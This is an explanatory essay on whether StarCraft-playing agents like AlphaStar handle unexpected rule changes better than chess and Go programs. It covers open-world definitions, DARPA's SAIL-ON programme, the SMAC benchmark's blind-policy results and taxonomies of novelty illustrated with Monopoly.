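# StarCraft, chess and Go as tests of how AI agents handle unexpected change

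## The games, the agents and the claim

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the competitive strategy games chess, Go and StarCraft to test what computer programs can learn to do. Chess and Go are board games with short rulebooks, and programs have beaten leading human players at both. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. StarCraft is a video game in which players manage an economy and fight a war on a map that neither player sees in full. Another DeepMind program, AlphaStar, reached the highest league of human players in the sequel, StarCraft II, in 2019.

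StarCraft looks more like life outside games than chess does, and some researchers have taken the programs that play it as the nearest thing yet to AI for an "open world", a setting in which objects or rules can change in ways nobody specified beforehand. Chess and Go serve as the opposite case. This contrast can blur the difference between a game that is hard because its fixed rules allow an enormous number of situations and one that is hard because its rules have changed since the player learned them.

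### Two board games and a war game

In chess, two players take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares, and the player who traps the opponent's king wins. In Go, they take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it by surrounding it, and the player who controls more territory at the end wins. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 250 in Go. Both are games of perfect information, meaning each player sees the whole board, and neither involves chance. A player who knows the rules could in principle work out every consequence of every move, but there are too many possible positions to do this in practice. Plaat estimates 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go.

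A one-on-one game of StarCraft II has no turns, so the opponent can keep acting while a player stops to think. Each player picks one of three "races" (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on buildings, soldiers and new technology. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper with which DeepMind and the game's publisher Blizzard opened the game to AI research, describes a "fog of war" that hides the regions where a player has no units, so players have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is building. Games last from a few minutes to an hour, and it may only become clear whether an early decision about which units to build was a good one much later, when the armies meet.

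StarCraft also offers far more options at each step than chess, with about 35, or Go, with about 250, on all the estimates cited here. The AlphaStar paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gives roughly 10^26, because a single action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as an action. The 2017 paper by Vinyals and colleagues gives about 10^8 for a point-and-click interface on a coarse screen, while Plaat cites estimates between 10^50 and 10^200.

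The 2017 paper nonetheless calls the game "mostly deterministic", with small random variations in weapon speed and in the order in which the software updates things. StarCraft players are surprised mostly by their opponent, including what the opponent does out of sight.

### How a program learns to play

In this field, an agent is a program that observes an environment, such as a game, and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the learned rule it uses to choose an action based on its observations. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. The history matters when information is hidden, because an enemy base that a scout saw two minutes ago is probably still there even if it is now out of sight. In the agents discussed here, the policy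 is a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

Reinforcement learning sets those parameters by trial and error. The agent plays a game to a win, draw or loss, and a training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make choices that tended to precede wins more likely. Learning this way takes an enormous number of games and requires opponents. Self-play provides them by having the agent play copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opponents improve as it does. As early as 1992, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon reached world-class level after learning by self-play.

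Another way to choose a move is search, in which the program uses the rules to work out its possible moves, the replies to each, and its answers to those replies. With 35 moves available at every turn, two moves by each side give about 1.5 million sequences, so a program must stop somewhere and estimate how good the resulting position is. Deep Blue did this with a hand-built scoring function and chips that evaluated 200 million positions a second. Search depends on a model of the game, because a program cannot look ahead past a rook move without some representation of how rooks move.

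DeepMind's AlphaZero combines all of this. Its network takes in a board position and produces two things, a probability for each possible move (**p**) and a forecast of the result (*v*). Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores promising lines by simulating many continuations, then uses both to arrive at better-considered move probabilities (**π**). After each game of self-play, training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the quantity

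*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where *z* is the actual result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The first term penalises bad forecasts. The middle term pulls the network's quick guesses towards the moves that the slower search preferred, and the last keeps the parameters from growing too large. A better network makes for better search, which in turn supplies better examples for the network.

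### AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

AlphaZero played chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of each game but no human games to study, and it began by playing at random. They used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate instance for each, so the instance that plays chess never learned Go. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a fuller evaluation, in which the system beat the strongest programs of its day. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion engine, it won 155 and lost six, and in Go it won 61% of its games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. According to the same announcement, AI systems that master one skill often fail on "even slightly modified tasks".

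AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, exists in more than one version. The version in DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each. It played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map, and could observe all visible units at once without moving a camera. A prototype that had to move the camera, and had trained for only seven days, lost an exhibition game to MaNa. The later version, described in Vinyals and colleagues' paper on AlphaStar, used a camera-like view, had a capped action rate, and played all three races. It learned first by imitating 971,000 recorded human games and then by league training, a form of self-play against a large and growing pool of opponents. Playing anonymously on Blizzard's public server, it earned a Grandmaster rating with each race and ranked above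 99.8% of rated human players. This is an elite level, but it falls short of AlphaZero's clear superiority over every human in chess. AlphaStar also does not use search. Anything it has learned about how StarCraft works is in its policy network, not in a separate model of the rules that it could consult.

OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy a structure in each other's base. Like StarCraft, the game runs in real time and hides much of the map. The agent chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at an average step and made about 20,000 choices in a game. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. After ten months of training, almost entirely by self-play, the agent beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Berner and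 colleagues note that in 3,140 of those wins the human side abandoned the game, often because it was already losing. The agent played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items, and hand-written scripts handled some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought equipment.

### The claim about StarCraft and open worlds

The claim about these agents comes from research on Monopoly. In February 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched a programme on AI that can deal with novelty. Its announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), contrasted the "rigid rules" of Go and chess with the shifting conditions that soldiers face. "Imagine if the rules for chess were changed mid-game," said Ted Senator, the programme's manager, who asked whether an AI system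 could work out that rooks now moved like bishops. Mayank Kejriwal and Shilpa Thomas, of the University of Southern California, used money from this programme to build GNOME, a Monopoly simulator that can change the game partway through a series, for example by adding dice.

Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, write that the AI community has come closest to agents for open worlds with its recent advances in "open-world" games (their quotation marks) such as StarCraft. They add that "it is not clear how one could build similar agents" that would react equally well to unanticipated novelty in chess or Go, which have prescribed rules. Unanticipated novelty is change that an agent's designers did not foresee, and the paper's everyday examples are a car that breaks down and plumbing that stops working.

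Kejriwal and Thomas posted the paper in July 2025, but it is a longer account of a demonstration they gave at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Thomas and Kejriwal, 2020). The paper describes that event as recent, and the newest works in its bibliography date from 2019. Its "recent advances" are therefore those of 2018 and 2019, including AlphaStar, so it is poor evidence of what AI could do in 2025. StarCraft research has since taken other directions, including language models that write StarCraft programs, though McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, found that the best human-written programs were still well ahead.

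The claim's meaning is also somewhat unclear. It may be about a finished agent, in which case it means that AlphaStar, as it stood at the end of training, would not cope if the rules of StarCraft changed. Kejriwal and Thomas say something close to this a few lines later, when they write that an agent trained on the default version of a domain "would likely not be able to deal with more advanced novelties" without retraining. Kejriwal had made the point more bluntly to a university reporter, saying that after a change for which an AI is not equipped "you have to go back and retrain the program" (Baker, 2020, *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?*).

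But "build similar agents" suggests a claim about method. An agent trained on chess or Go with AlphaStar's method might still be unable to handle changed rules. A method and the agents it produces need separate treatment. AlphaZero's algorithm, for example, mastered three games, but each trained instance plays only one. To test the claim about finished agents, an experimenter would change StarCraft and measure how far AlphaStar's results fell without updating its parameters. To test the claim about method, the experimenter would use AlphaStar's method to train a new agent on ordinary chess, then change the game.

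On either interpretation, "equally well" presupposes that StarCraft agents already react well to something unexpected. Inferring from AlphaStar's rating that it can handle unexpected change in general requires three premises.

1. StarCraft is unpredictable in the way that open worlds are.
2. Strong play in StarCraft shows that an agent handles this unpredictability.
3. The ability to handle it carries over to games whose rules have changed.

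Kejriwal and Thomas do not present the argument in this form or endorse all of it. They rely on premises 1 and 2 when they describe StarCraft agents as the closest approach to open-world agents, but they express doubt about the carry-over in premise 3 with the words "not clear". The opening premises seem natural in light of DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, which lists the need to "adapt to unexpected situations" among the things that make StarCraft hard for AI.

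An invented case illustrates premise 3. Suppose an opponent secretly builds an air force in a corner of the map and attacks AlphaStar's workers from above. The attack may come as a surprise, but flying units behave as they always have, and AlphaStar met plenty of them in training. Now suppose the rules change so that flying units can no longer shoot at anything on the ground. An agent that has learned to rush its defences home whenever aircraft appear would be wasting its time because of the rule change, not because of anything the opponent did. According to premise 3, handling the first situation well is a reason to expect competence in the second.

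## What an open world is, and how far StarCraft is one

"Open world" has at least three meanings, and whether StarCraft agents come close to agents for open worlds depends on the meaning.

Open-world video games, such as Minecraft and Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas, let players roam a large virtual world and pursue goals in whatever order they like. A standard StarCraft II match isn't open-world in this sense, because it takes place on a bounded map and ends when one player achieves the single objective that both share.

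A looser usage of "open world" covers any game that is large, partly hidden and played in real time. StarCraft fits this usage very well. Plaat cites an estimate of 10^1685 possible states for real-time strategy games, far more than for chess or Go. But size alone does not make a world open. For example, the maker of a combination lock with a thousand ten-digit dials has provided for all 10^1000 of its settings.

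In the third sense, the one at issue in AI research, a world is open if it can change in ways that nobody specified in advance. In a closed world, the possible objects, actions and rules are all fixed before the agent acts. By this standard, noughts and crosses becomes open if someone can change its rules halfway through. A game can be closed even if it has 10^1685 states.

Kejriwal and Thomas move between these meanings. They put "open-world" in quotation marks, as if borrowing the label from gamers, but then explain the open world as one where "not every situation is knowable in advance". Taken literally, that definition includes chess, since nobody can list all its positions. Earlier in the paper they are stricter. They write that researchers usually develop an agent for a "default" game that stays the same during play, so all the variation comes from chance or other agents' decisions.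 They are pointing out a gap in existing research, and their description of the default game fits a StarCraft match as well as it fits chess.

AI researchers use the term "open world" in different senses, which Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, sorts into "partially open" and "fully open" worlds. Xu argues that only a fully open world can test intelligence, because a partially open one tends to reward skills specific to the problem. Xu still considers closed and partially open worlds useful if researchers examine the assumptions built into their systems.

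### From databases to DARPA

The terms "open world" and "closed world" are older than this research on agents. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, used them for two ways of answering questions from a database. Suppose an airline's database has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse. Most people would conclude that the airline does not fly that route. They are making the closed-world assumption, under which anything that does not follow from the database is false. For a database DB, a property P and an individual *c*, the assumption is

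if DB ⊬ P(*c*), then ¬P(*c*)

where ⊬ means "does not prove" and ¬ means "not". Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question undecided.

Reiter pointed out that the closed-world assumption presumes complete knowledge of the domain and can produce contradictions where that knowledge has gaps. For example, if a database records only that a suitcase is in either Paris or Rome, it proves neither that the suitcase is in Paris nor that it is in Rome. Under the assumption, both claims are then false, which contradicts the record.

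The related domain closure assumption, which Reiter (1981) describes in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, is closer to what AI researchers now mean by a closed world. Under this assumption, the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. This rules out unknown things as well as unknown facts about known things. A chess program with a list of six kinds of piece relies on something similar. Neither assumption concerns change over time, which is central to the later work on agents.

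DARPA's 2019 programme, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), made change the main problem. DARPA announced that it wanted machines to move from "closed-world problem solving within confined boundaries" to fluid and novel situations. Ted Senator said a system would have to recognise that the world has changed, work out how, adapt its response, and update its model of the world, all without retraining on a large data set. His reason was that self-driving cars had learned from tens of millions of miles on roads with known rules, but nobody could collect similar data for military vehicles that travel off-road through hostile country.

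The programme also funded software that generates novel situations. Kejriwal and Thomas designed their Monopoly simulator so that the people who introduce changes work separately from the teams that build the agents, which keeps the teams from preparing for a particular change. The programme has finished, according to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page.

Pat Langley, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, drew on Senator's presentation of SAIL-ON to state the problem more exactly in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019). An agent has expertise that is good enough for some range of environments, until "sudden, unannounced changes" make its performance worse. From limited experience of the changed environment, the agent must find out when the change occurred and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow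 coastal water that enters a new region, where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers and currents near a volcanic vent push it upwards. The vehicle has to notice that something is wrong, trace the problem to a particular piece of its knowledge, and repair that piece. Langley considered reinforcement learning impractical for this because it needs millions of repeated runs and the vehicle has no simulator of the new region.

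Langley also assumes that the changes last, so that coping with them takes long-term learning rather than a brief adjustment. A surprise attack in StarCraft may ruin a player's plans, but the game works the same way afterward.

An open world can still have limits on what happens in it. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, complains that the phrase "open world" has led some researchers to think the problem must be entirely unconstrained, which would make it hopeless. Changes usually affect only part of an environment, so most of what an agent already knows stays true and helps it work out the rest.

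*Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. It describes the goal of such learning as detecting, characterising and adapting to "structurally unexpected" changes, and argues that a fully developed system should be "antifragile" rather than merely robust. A robust system withstands shocks, while an antifragile one also gets better at handling them, as the immune system does. A StarCraft rating earned under constant rules cannot measure whether an agent improves in this way.

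### StarCraft beside chess, Go and Monopoly

Ordinary Monopoly is a closed game with 40 spaces, two dice and 32 cards. It becomes open when an experimenter changes it, as in Kejriwal and Thomas's simulator, so it is a useful addition to the other games.

| | Chess | Go | StarCraft II | Monopoly with injected changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | None | None | A lot, because of the fog of war | Little (the order of the cards) |
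| Chance | None | None | Slight | A lot (dice and cards) |
| Simultaneous action | No | No | Yes | No |
| Size of action space | About 35 moves | About 250 moves | About 10^8 to 10^26, depending on the interface | Very large |
| Fixed list of units and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes, within one version | No |
| Rules stable during play | Yes | Yes | Yes, within one version | No |

StarCraft II differs greatly from chess in hidden information, simultaneous action and the number of available actions, and slightly in chance. But like chess, any one version of the game has stable rules and a fixed list of units and actions. Monopoly with injected changes is the only open world in the table, although its players take turns and can see nearly everything, so an open world does not require simultaneous action or much hidden information.

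All the units in a StarCraft match come from a list that existed before the match began, though a player needs the right buildings to get the more advanced ones. The possible actions are also listed in advance. In their 2017 research interface, Vinyals and colleagues defined about 300 action functions, such as "move" or "select units in a rectangle", which take 13 types of argument, such as a point on the screen. The interface shows the agent which of these functions it can use at each step. Progress in the game makes more of them available but doesn't add any to the list.

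The same point has a mathematical form. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, who trained agents on recorded human games of StarCraft II, describe the game as a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has five parts:

(*S*, *A*, *P*, *r*, *I*)

*S* is a finite set of states and *A* a finite set of actions. *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The reward *r* is 1 in a winning state, −1 in a losing state and 0 otherwise, and *I* gives the probabilities of the starting states. Mathieu and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, StarCraft needs a version of this model in which the player sees only part of the state.

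Chess fits the same description with a smaller *S* and *A*. A game is closed as long as its five parts don't change, no matter how large *S* is or how little of it a player can see. Kejriwal and Thomas's changes to Monopoly alter these parts. A third die changes *P* because it changes the odds of landing on each space, and a new kind of building adds to both *S* and *A*.

### StarCraft battles fought blind

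A test built on StarCraft can be much more predictable than the full game. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a popular set of 14 small combat scenarios made with StarCraft II. In each one, a team of learning agents fights an army run by the game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules. Each agent controls one unit and sees only the area around that unit. By 2022, the best methods were winning nearly every fight in most scenarios.

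Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether the agents needed to observe the fight at all. They trained "blind" policies whose only inputs were the time step and the agent's own identity number. These policies got no information about where the enemies were, or even whether any were left, so they could learn only a schedule of what to do at each step. Ellis and colleagues compared them with policies that received the usual observations, using two standard learning algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX.

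The blind policies did worse overall than policies with full observations, but still surprisingly well. In several of the easier scenarios, the blind policies trained with MAPPO did just as well as those with full observations. In a fight between 27 units and 30, they did much worse but still won often. The blind policies failed entirely in only four of the 14 scenarios. In one of these, six soldiers have to block a narrow corridor so that 24 smaller enemies cannot surround them.

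Ellis and colleagues based the test on a simple fact about predictable environments. Suppose every fight starts from the same state *s*₀, and the next state depends only on the current state and the team's actions:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … then determines the whole fight. A team that finds a winning sequence can win every time by repeating it, without observing the fight. This is true even if the enemy reacts, as long as it always reacts the same way to the same situation, because its reactions are then part of *f*. Similarly, someone who has beaten a chess program that always answers a position with the same move can beat it again blindfolded by replaying the game.

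A second check measured how well the time step alone could predict the forecasts of future reward made by teams trained with QMIX. The typical error was 5% to 10% of the average forecast for most of a fight and peaked at about 15%. The teams' observations therefore added little information beyond the time step.

Ellis and colleagues responded with a new version of the test, SMACv2. It picks the units in each army at random and varies where they start, so that the armies mirror each other in some fights and the enemy surrounds the learning team in others. It also gives each type of unit its true sight and attack ranges (apart from a minimum attack range) instead of one range for all. Blind policies could not learn to play any of the new scenarios well. Sighted policies reached roughly even results when the armies were equal in number, but won very few fights when outnumbered, especially at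 20 against 23.

A harder variant also guarantees sight of an enemy only to the first agent that spots it. In the recommended setting, that agent's teammates never see the enemy, even at close range. Both MAPPO and QMIX struggled to reach even modest results. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) built on the same diagnosis and introduced another version, MessySMAC, with noisy observations and more varied starting states.

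SMACv2 is less predictable than SMAC, but it is no more open. It uses three unit types for each race and picks them with the same probabilities in training and testing. An agent may face an army it has never seen, but that army is drawn from the same distribution it trained on.

The results for blind policies do not carry over to the full game of StarCraft II. SMAC leaves out the economy and involves little scouting because the armies start close together. The opponent is always the built-in AI, whose strategies Vinyals and colleagues describe as "fairly narrow and thus easily exploitable". A human opponent might attack in the third minute of one match and the tenth minute of the next, and a policy that follows a memorised schedule could not respond. Mathieu and colleagues observe that most of the randomness in the full game comes from not knowing the opponent's policy.

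### The case for calling StarCraft open

The best argument for calling StarCraft an open world is therefore that human players can always invent new strategies. The rules list every unit and action, but no strategies. Players also have a reason to invent them, because StarCraft's strategies form cycles, as Mathieu and colleagues note. One strategy may beat a second, and the second a third, while the third beats the first. Strategies therefore can't simply be ranked from best to worst, and when one becomes popular, players can gain by finding another that beats it.

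SAIL-ON's terms partly support this argument. DARPA listed "an adversary's surprise actions" among the changing conditions that AI systems handle badly. The programme's definition of novelty also covers violations of an agent's assumptions about other agents, as well as about the environment.

The mathematics supports it up to a point. Leaving hidden information aside, write *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*) for the probability that the game moves to state *s*′ when the agent does *a* and its opponent does *b*, and σ(*b* | *s*) for the probability that the opponent chooses *b*. The agent then faces

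*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ_b σ(*b* | *s*) · *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

where the sum runs over everything the opponent might do. A new strategy changes σ, and a new rule changes *T*. Either one changes *P*, which is what the agent experiences. An agent that has learned only what tends to happen after its own actions may be unable to tell a new strategy from a new rule.

But this argument applies just as well to chess and Go, whose players also invent strategies. If inventive opponents make StarCraft an open world, they make chess one too, which removes the contrast Kejriwal and Thomas draw between the games. StarCraft may leave more room for invention, but that is a difference of degree.

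New strategies and new rules also differ in how much of a player's knowledge remains true. If only σ changes, everything the player knows about *T* still holds, so someone who understands how the units work can in principle counter an attack that nobody has tried before. If *T* changes, that understanding is partly wrong. It therefore makes sense to classify an unfamiliar strategy as a difficulty within a closed world, even though it may surprise an agent as much as a new rule would.

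### Five borderline cases

An unseen build order is an easy case. A build order is the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. A new one uses the same buildings and units as earlier build orders, so it changes σ but not *T*.

When an army is hidden, the agent lacks information, but nothing has changed. Here the meaning of "open world" in logic differs from its meaning in research on agents. A StarCraft player who has not seen an enemy army must not conclude that there isn't one, so the player has to reason about such facts under Reiter's open-world assumption. But any army that appears will consist of units from the known list, so the domain is closed.

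Maps are harder to classify, because whether a world is open to an agent depends partly on what the agent's training has covered. A new map rearranges familiar elements such as ramps, bottlenecks and islands, which changes where units can go but not the units themselves. Mathieu and colleagues trained and tested their agents on the same ten maps. If an agent relied on the layouts of those ten, some of its assumptions would be false on an eleventh, so the new map would be a novelty for that agent, though not a rule change. For an agent trained on thousands of randomly generated maps, the same map might be ordinary.

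A patch, or update from the publisher, changes the rules of the game if it changes how much damage a unit does. The effect can be tiny. Mathieu and colleagues used human games from two balance patches and judged the differences between the patches small enough to ignore. But if a patch halved a unit's damage, the agent might need to avoid fights it had learned to win. Patches arrive between matches, and human players can read about them beforehand. A trained policy that takes in only the state of the game cannot, so for the agent the change is unannounced, as Langley's definition requires. In this respect, StarCraft II is more open than chess across patches, but not within a single match.

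The clearest case is a new unit. Suppose an update gave one race a machine that could tunnel under walls. The game would have more units and actions, and a sealed base would no longer be safe. Langley counts new categories of object among the changes that an open-world learner has to handle. An agent with a fixed set of inputs and outputs might be unable to represent the machine when an opponent used it, or to build one itself.

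## What counts as novelty

A tunnelling machine added in a game update is new to an agent that has never encountered one. It is harder to judge whether a missile that flies slightly further than before, or a Monopoly square in a new colour, counts as novel. Researchers have proposed several definitions of novelty, which give different results for cases like these.

### Three definitions

Kejriwal and Thomas quote DARPA's original SAIL-ON announcement, which defines novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions" in an agent's model of the world, including other agents, the environment and their interactions. A Monopoly program makes an explicit assumption if a line of its code sets the number of dice to two. The same assumption is implicit in a neural network that has only played with two dice, because its way of playing is suited to two dice.

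Kejriwal and Thomas think this definition is good but very broad. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*. If missiles have a maximum range of 50 km in an agent's model of the world, a missile that flies 51 km is technically novel, though it would probably make no difference to the agent.

Jonathan Balloch's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), defines a novelty more narrowly, as a "sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change in an interactive environment" that turns one environment or task into another. The worlds before and after the change each have constant rules, so the definition excludes gradual change, such as a robot's sensor slowly losing its accuracy.

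The most formal account comes from Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. Write *E* for the record of every state of the world an agent has experienced, *D* for a measure of how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and δ for the largest difference that still counts as "the same". A state *w*′ is a novelty in the world if

min over *w* in *E* of *D*(*w*, *w*′) > δ

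This means even the most similar recorded state differs from *w*′ by more than δ. Boult and colleagues define novelty separately for what reaches the agent's sensors and for what the agent flags as new. An agent can therefore face something new that it cannot perceive, or perceive it and fail to recognise it as new. They leave the choice of *D* and δ to the researcher, and each choice gives a different theory of novelty.

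The definitions differ on whether a legal chess position that an agent has never seen counts as novel. Under Balloch's definition it does not, because the environment has not changed. Under SAIL-ON's, it counts only if it violates one of the agent's assumptions. For Boult and colleagues, the answer depends on the difference measure *D*. The position may well be novel if *D* counts the pieces that stand on different squares, but not if *D* compares how the game responds to moves. They chose the second kind of measure for their worked example, CartPole, in which a simulated cart has to keep a pole upright. Under that measure, the difference between any two states of the same world is zero.

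The definition of novelty matters for StarCraft because nearly every match produces situations that no agent has met. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) reserves the term "open-world novelty" for changes in a world's mechanics, such as the house rules that families add to Monopoly, and distinguishes these from the new observations that any learner comes across while exploring. It classes the games that reinforcement learning has mastered, including real-time strategy games, as closed worlds.

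The definitions also disagree about whether a change that comes back is still novel. Suppose a Monopoly agent plays a few games with three dice, learns nothing from them, and plays with three dice again a year later. The third die is novel by SAIL-ON's definition, because the agent's model still assumes two dice. It is not novel by Boult and colleagues' definition, because *E* includes everything the agent has experienced, whether or not the agent remembers it. It is not novel by Balloch's definition either, which requires a change to be "previously unseen".

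Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is playing. They object to any definition that depends on an agent's experience, because two agents with different histories would then never face the same novelty, and nobody could compare how well they cope with it. At the other extreme, *RAPid-Learn* (2022) describes a method for agents whose plans fail in a changed world. It counts something as novel only if the agent cannot work it out by reasoning or from experience, so an agent that reasons better meets fewer novelties.

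Anyone comparing a StarCraft agent with a chess agent needs both a definition of novelty based on the environment, to identify what changed, and one based on experience, to indicate how well prepared each agent was.

### New frequencies and new things

Distributional novelty changes how often familiar things occur. A loaded die still has six faces, and a StarCraft server where most players suddenly choose Zerg still has three races. Structural novelty adds new things or rules, such as a third kind of building in Monopoly. Kejriwal and Thomas observe that researchers have studied structural novelty far less. They note that in the usual machine-learning test, even the "new" examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

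An agent detects the two kinds differently. It can see a third die on the table immediately, but a single six is no evidence of a loaded die. Peng and colleagues point out that an agent has to track the rolls until it can be confident that the frequencies have shifted.

Boult and colleagues allow a shift in probabilities to count as novelty even if no new object appears, provided the description of the world includes those probabilities. Molineaux and colleagues mainly distinguish changes to how a world works from changes to how its starting situations arise. On their account, a loaded die is the same kind of change as a new rule, because it alters what happens after a player rolls. If a StarCraft server offered its usual maps in different proportions, only the starting situations would change.

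Kejriwal and Thomas also sort novelties by what they affect. They concentrate on the first three categories below in their Monopoly simulator and list the other three as future work. The StarCraft example is invented.

| Category | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A property of a familiar thing | Boardwalk, a blue property in Monopoly, turns lime green |
| Class | The kinds of thing that exist | Monopoly gains a building that is neither a house nor a hotel |
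| Representation | How the game describes or displays things | The screen in Angry Birds is upside down |
| Interaction | What players or objects can do to or with each other | Monopoly players may collude |
| Environment | The general setting | An agent trained on the US Monopoly board plays on the British one |
| Rule | A constraint on everything in the game | Every StarCraft unit waits two seconds before obeying an order |

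The boundaries between categories of novelty are loose. Kejriwal and Thomas treat an extra die as a class novelty even though dice are a familiar class. A SAIL-ON working group drew up a longer list of eight levels, but its sixth level is "rules" in the version Chadwick and colleagues print and "environments" in the one Molineaux and colleagues use. Molineaux and colleagues say the definitions were ambiguous enough that the groups creating novelties followed different standards.

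A novelty can also change the rules without belonging to the "rule" category. A new building, for example, gives players a new action. Anything that alters which actions are possible, what they do, or how a player wins is a rule change in the ordinary sense. An upside-down screen alters none of these, although it may ruin an agent's play.

### Why an unfamiliar opponent is a separate case

SAIL-ON's definition mentions other agents, and three of the working group's eight levels concern them: new kinds of agent, new behaviour by agents, and new goals. Chadwick and colleagues illustrate new goals with a missile site that has been guarding an ammunition store and is ordered to destroy a fighter jet instead. A StarCraft equivalent would be an opponent who sends workers to attack in the first minute. If an agent has assumed that workers stay at home and mine, a SAIL-ON researcher could correctly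 call the attack a novelty because it violates that assumption.

There is still good reason to treat a new strategy separately from a rule change. As shown earlier, a new strategy leaves the player's knowledge of the game intact. A chess program that uses search can look ahead accurately from an opening it has never seen, because its model of how the pieces move is still correct. If rooks start to move like bishops, the same program will plan long sequences of moves that are no longer legal, and searching further ahead will not help because its model is wrong.

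Using one label for both cases would also settle the question about StarCraft by definition. The third premise of the argument from AlphaStar's rating is that an agent's skill at handling surprises carries over to changed rules. If a surprise attack and a changed rule are both called "novelty", a win against an inventive opponent would seem to support that premise, even though it is evidence only about opponents. Balloch largely avoids this problem by leaving changes in other agents' behaviour out of the classification of novelties, and acknowledges the omission as a limitation in the dissertation.

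### Two changes to a Monopoly board

Kejriwal and Thomas consider what would happen in Monopoly if Boardwalk alone turned lime green, a colour that no other property has. Boardwalk and Park Place are the most expensive properties on the US board, and the only two blue ones. A player has to own every property of a colour before building on any of them, and buildings push rents high enough to bankrupt people. After the change, Boardwalk and Park Place would each be a complete colour group, so the owner of either could start building on it at once.

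Repainting both properties lime green would matter much less than repainting only one. They would still form a pair, and a player would still need both, so almost nothing would change. An agent that could not adapt could keep playing as before, as long as its software did not crash on an unknown colour.

In the framework of Boult and colleagues, the choice of *D* determines which of the two recolourings ranks as the larger change. A measure that counts altered squares gives 1 for the first recolouring and 2 for the second. A measure of how much the best strategy changes gives a large number for the first and roughly zero for the second.

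An agent can also easily miss the recolouring of Boardwalk alone. If it has learned to collect both properties before building, it can keep doing so, and it will beat opponents who have not noticed the change either. Balloch uses the term "shortcut" for a change that opens a quicker route to the goal. In the dissertation's example, a locked door becomes unlocked, but an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching the key. Balloch's other two types are the "barrier", which makes the best solution longer, and the "delta", which changes the best solution but leaves it about as long, as when the door needs a different key.

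Kejriwal and Thomas's second example adds dice. Oriental Avenue and Connecticut Avenue are in the same colour group, three squares apart. With two dice, two of the 36 equally likely rolls (1 and 2, or 2 and 1) move a player exactly three squares. With three dice, only one roll in 216 does, because all three dice must show a one. With four dice, no roll does, because the smallest possible total is four.

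| Dice | Chance of moving exactly three squares |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2/36, or about 5.6% |
| 3 | 1/216, or about 0.5% |
| 4 | 0 |

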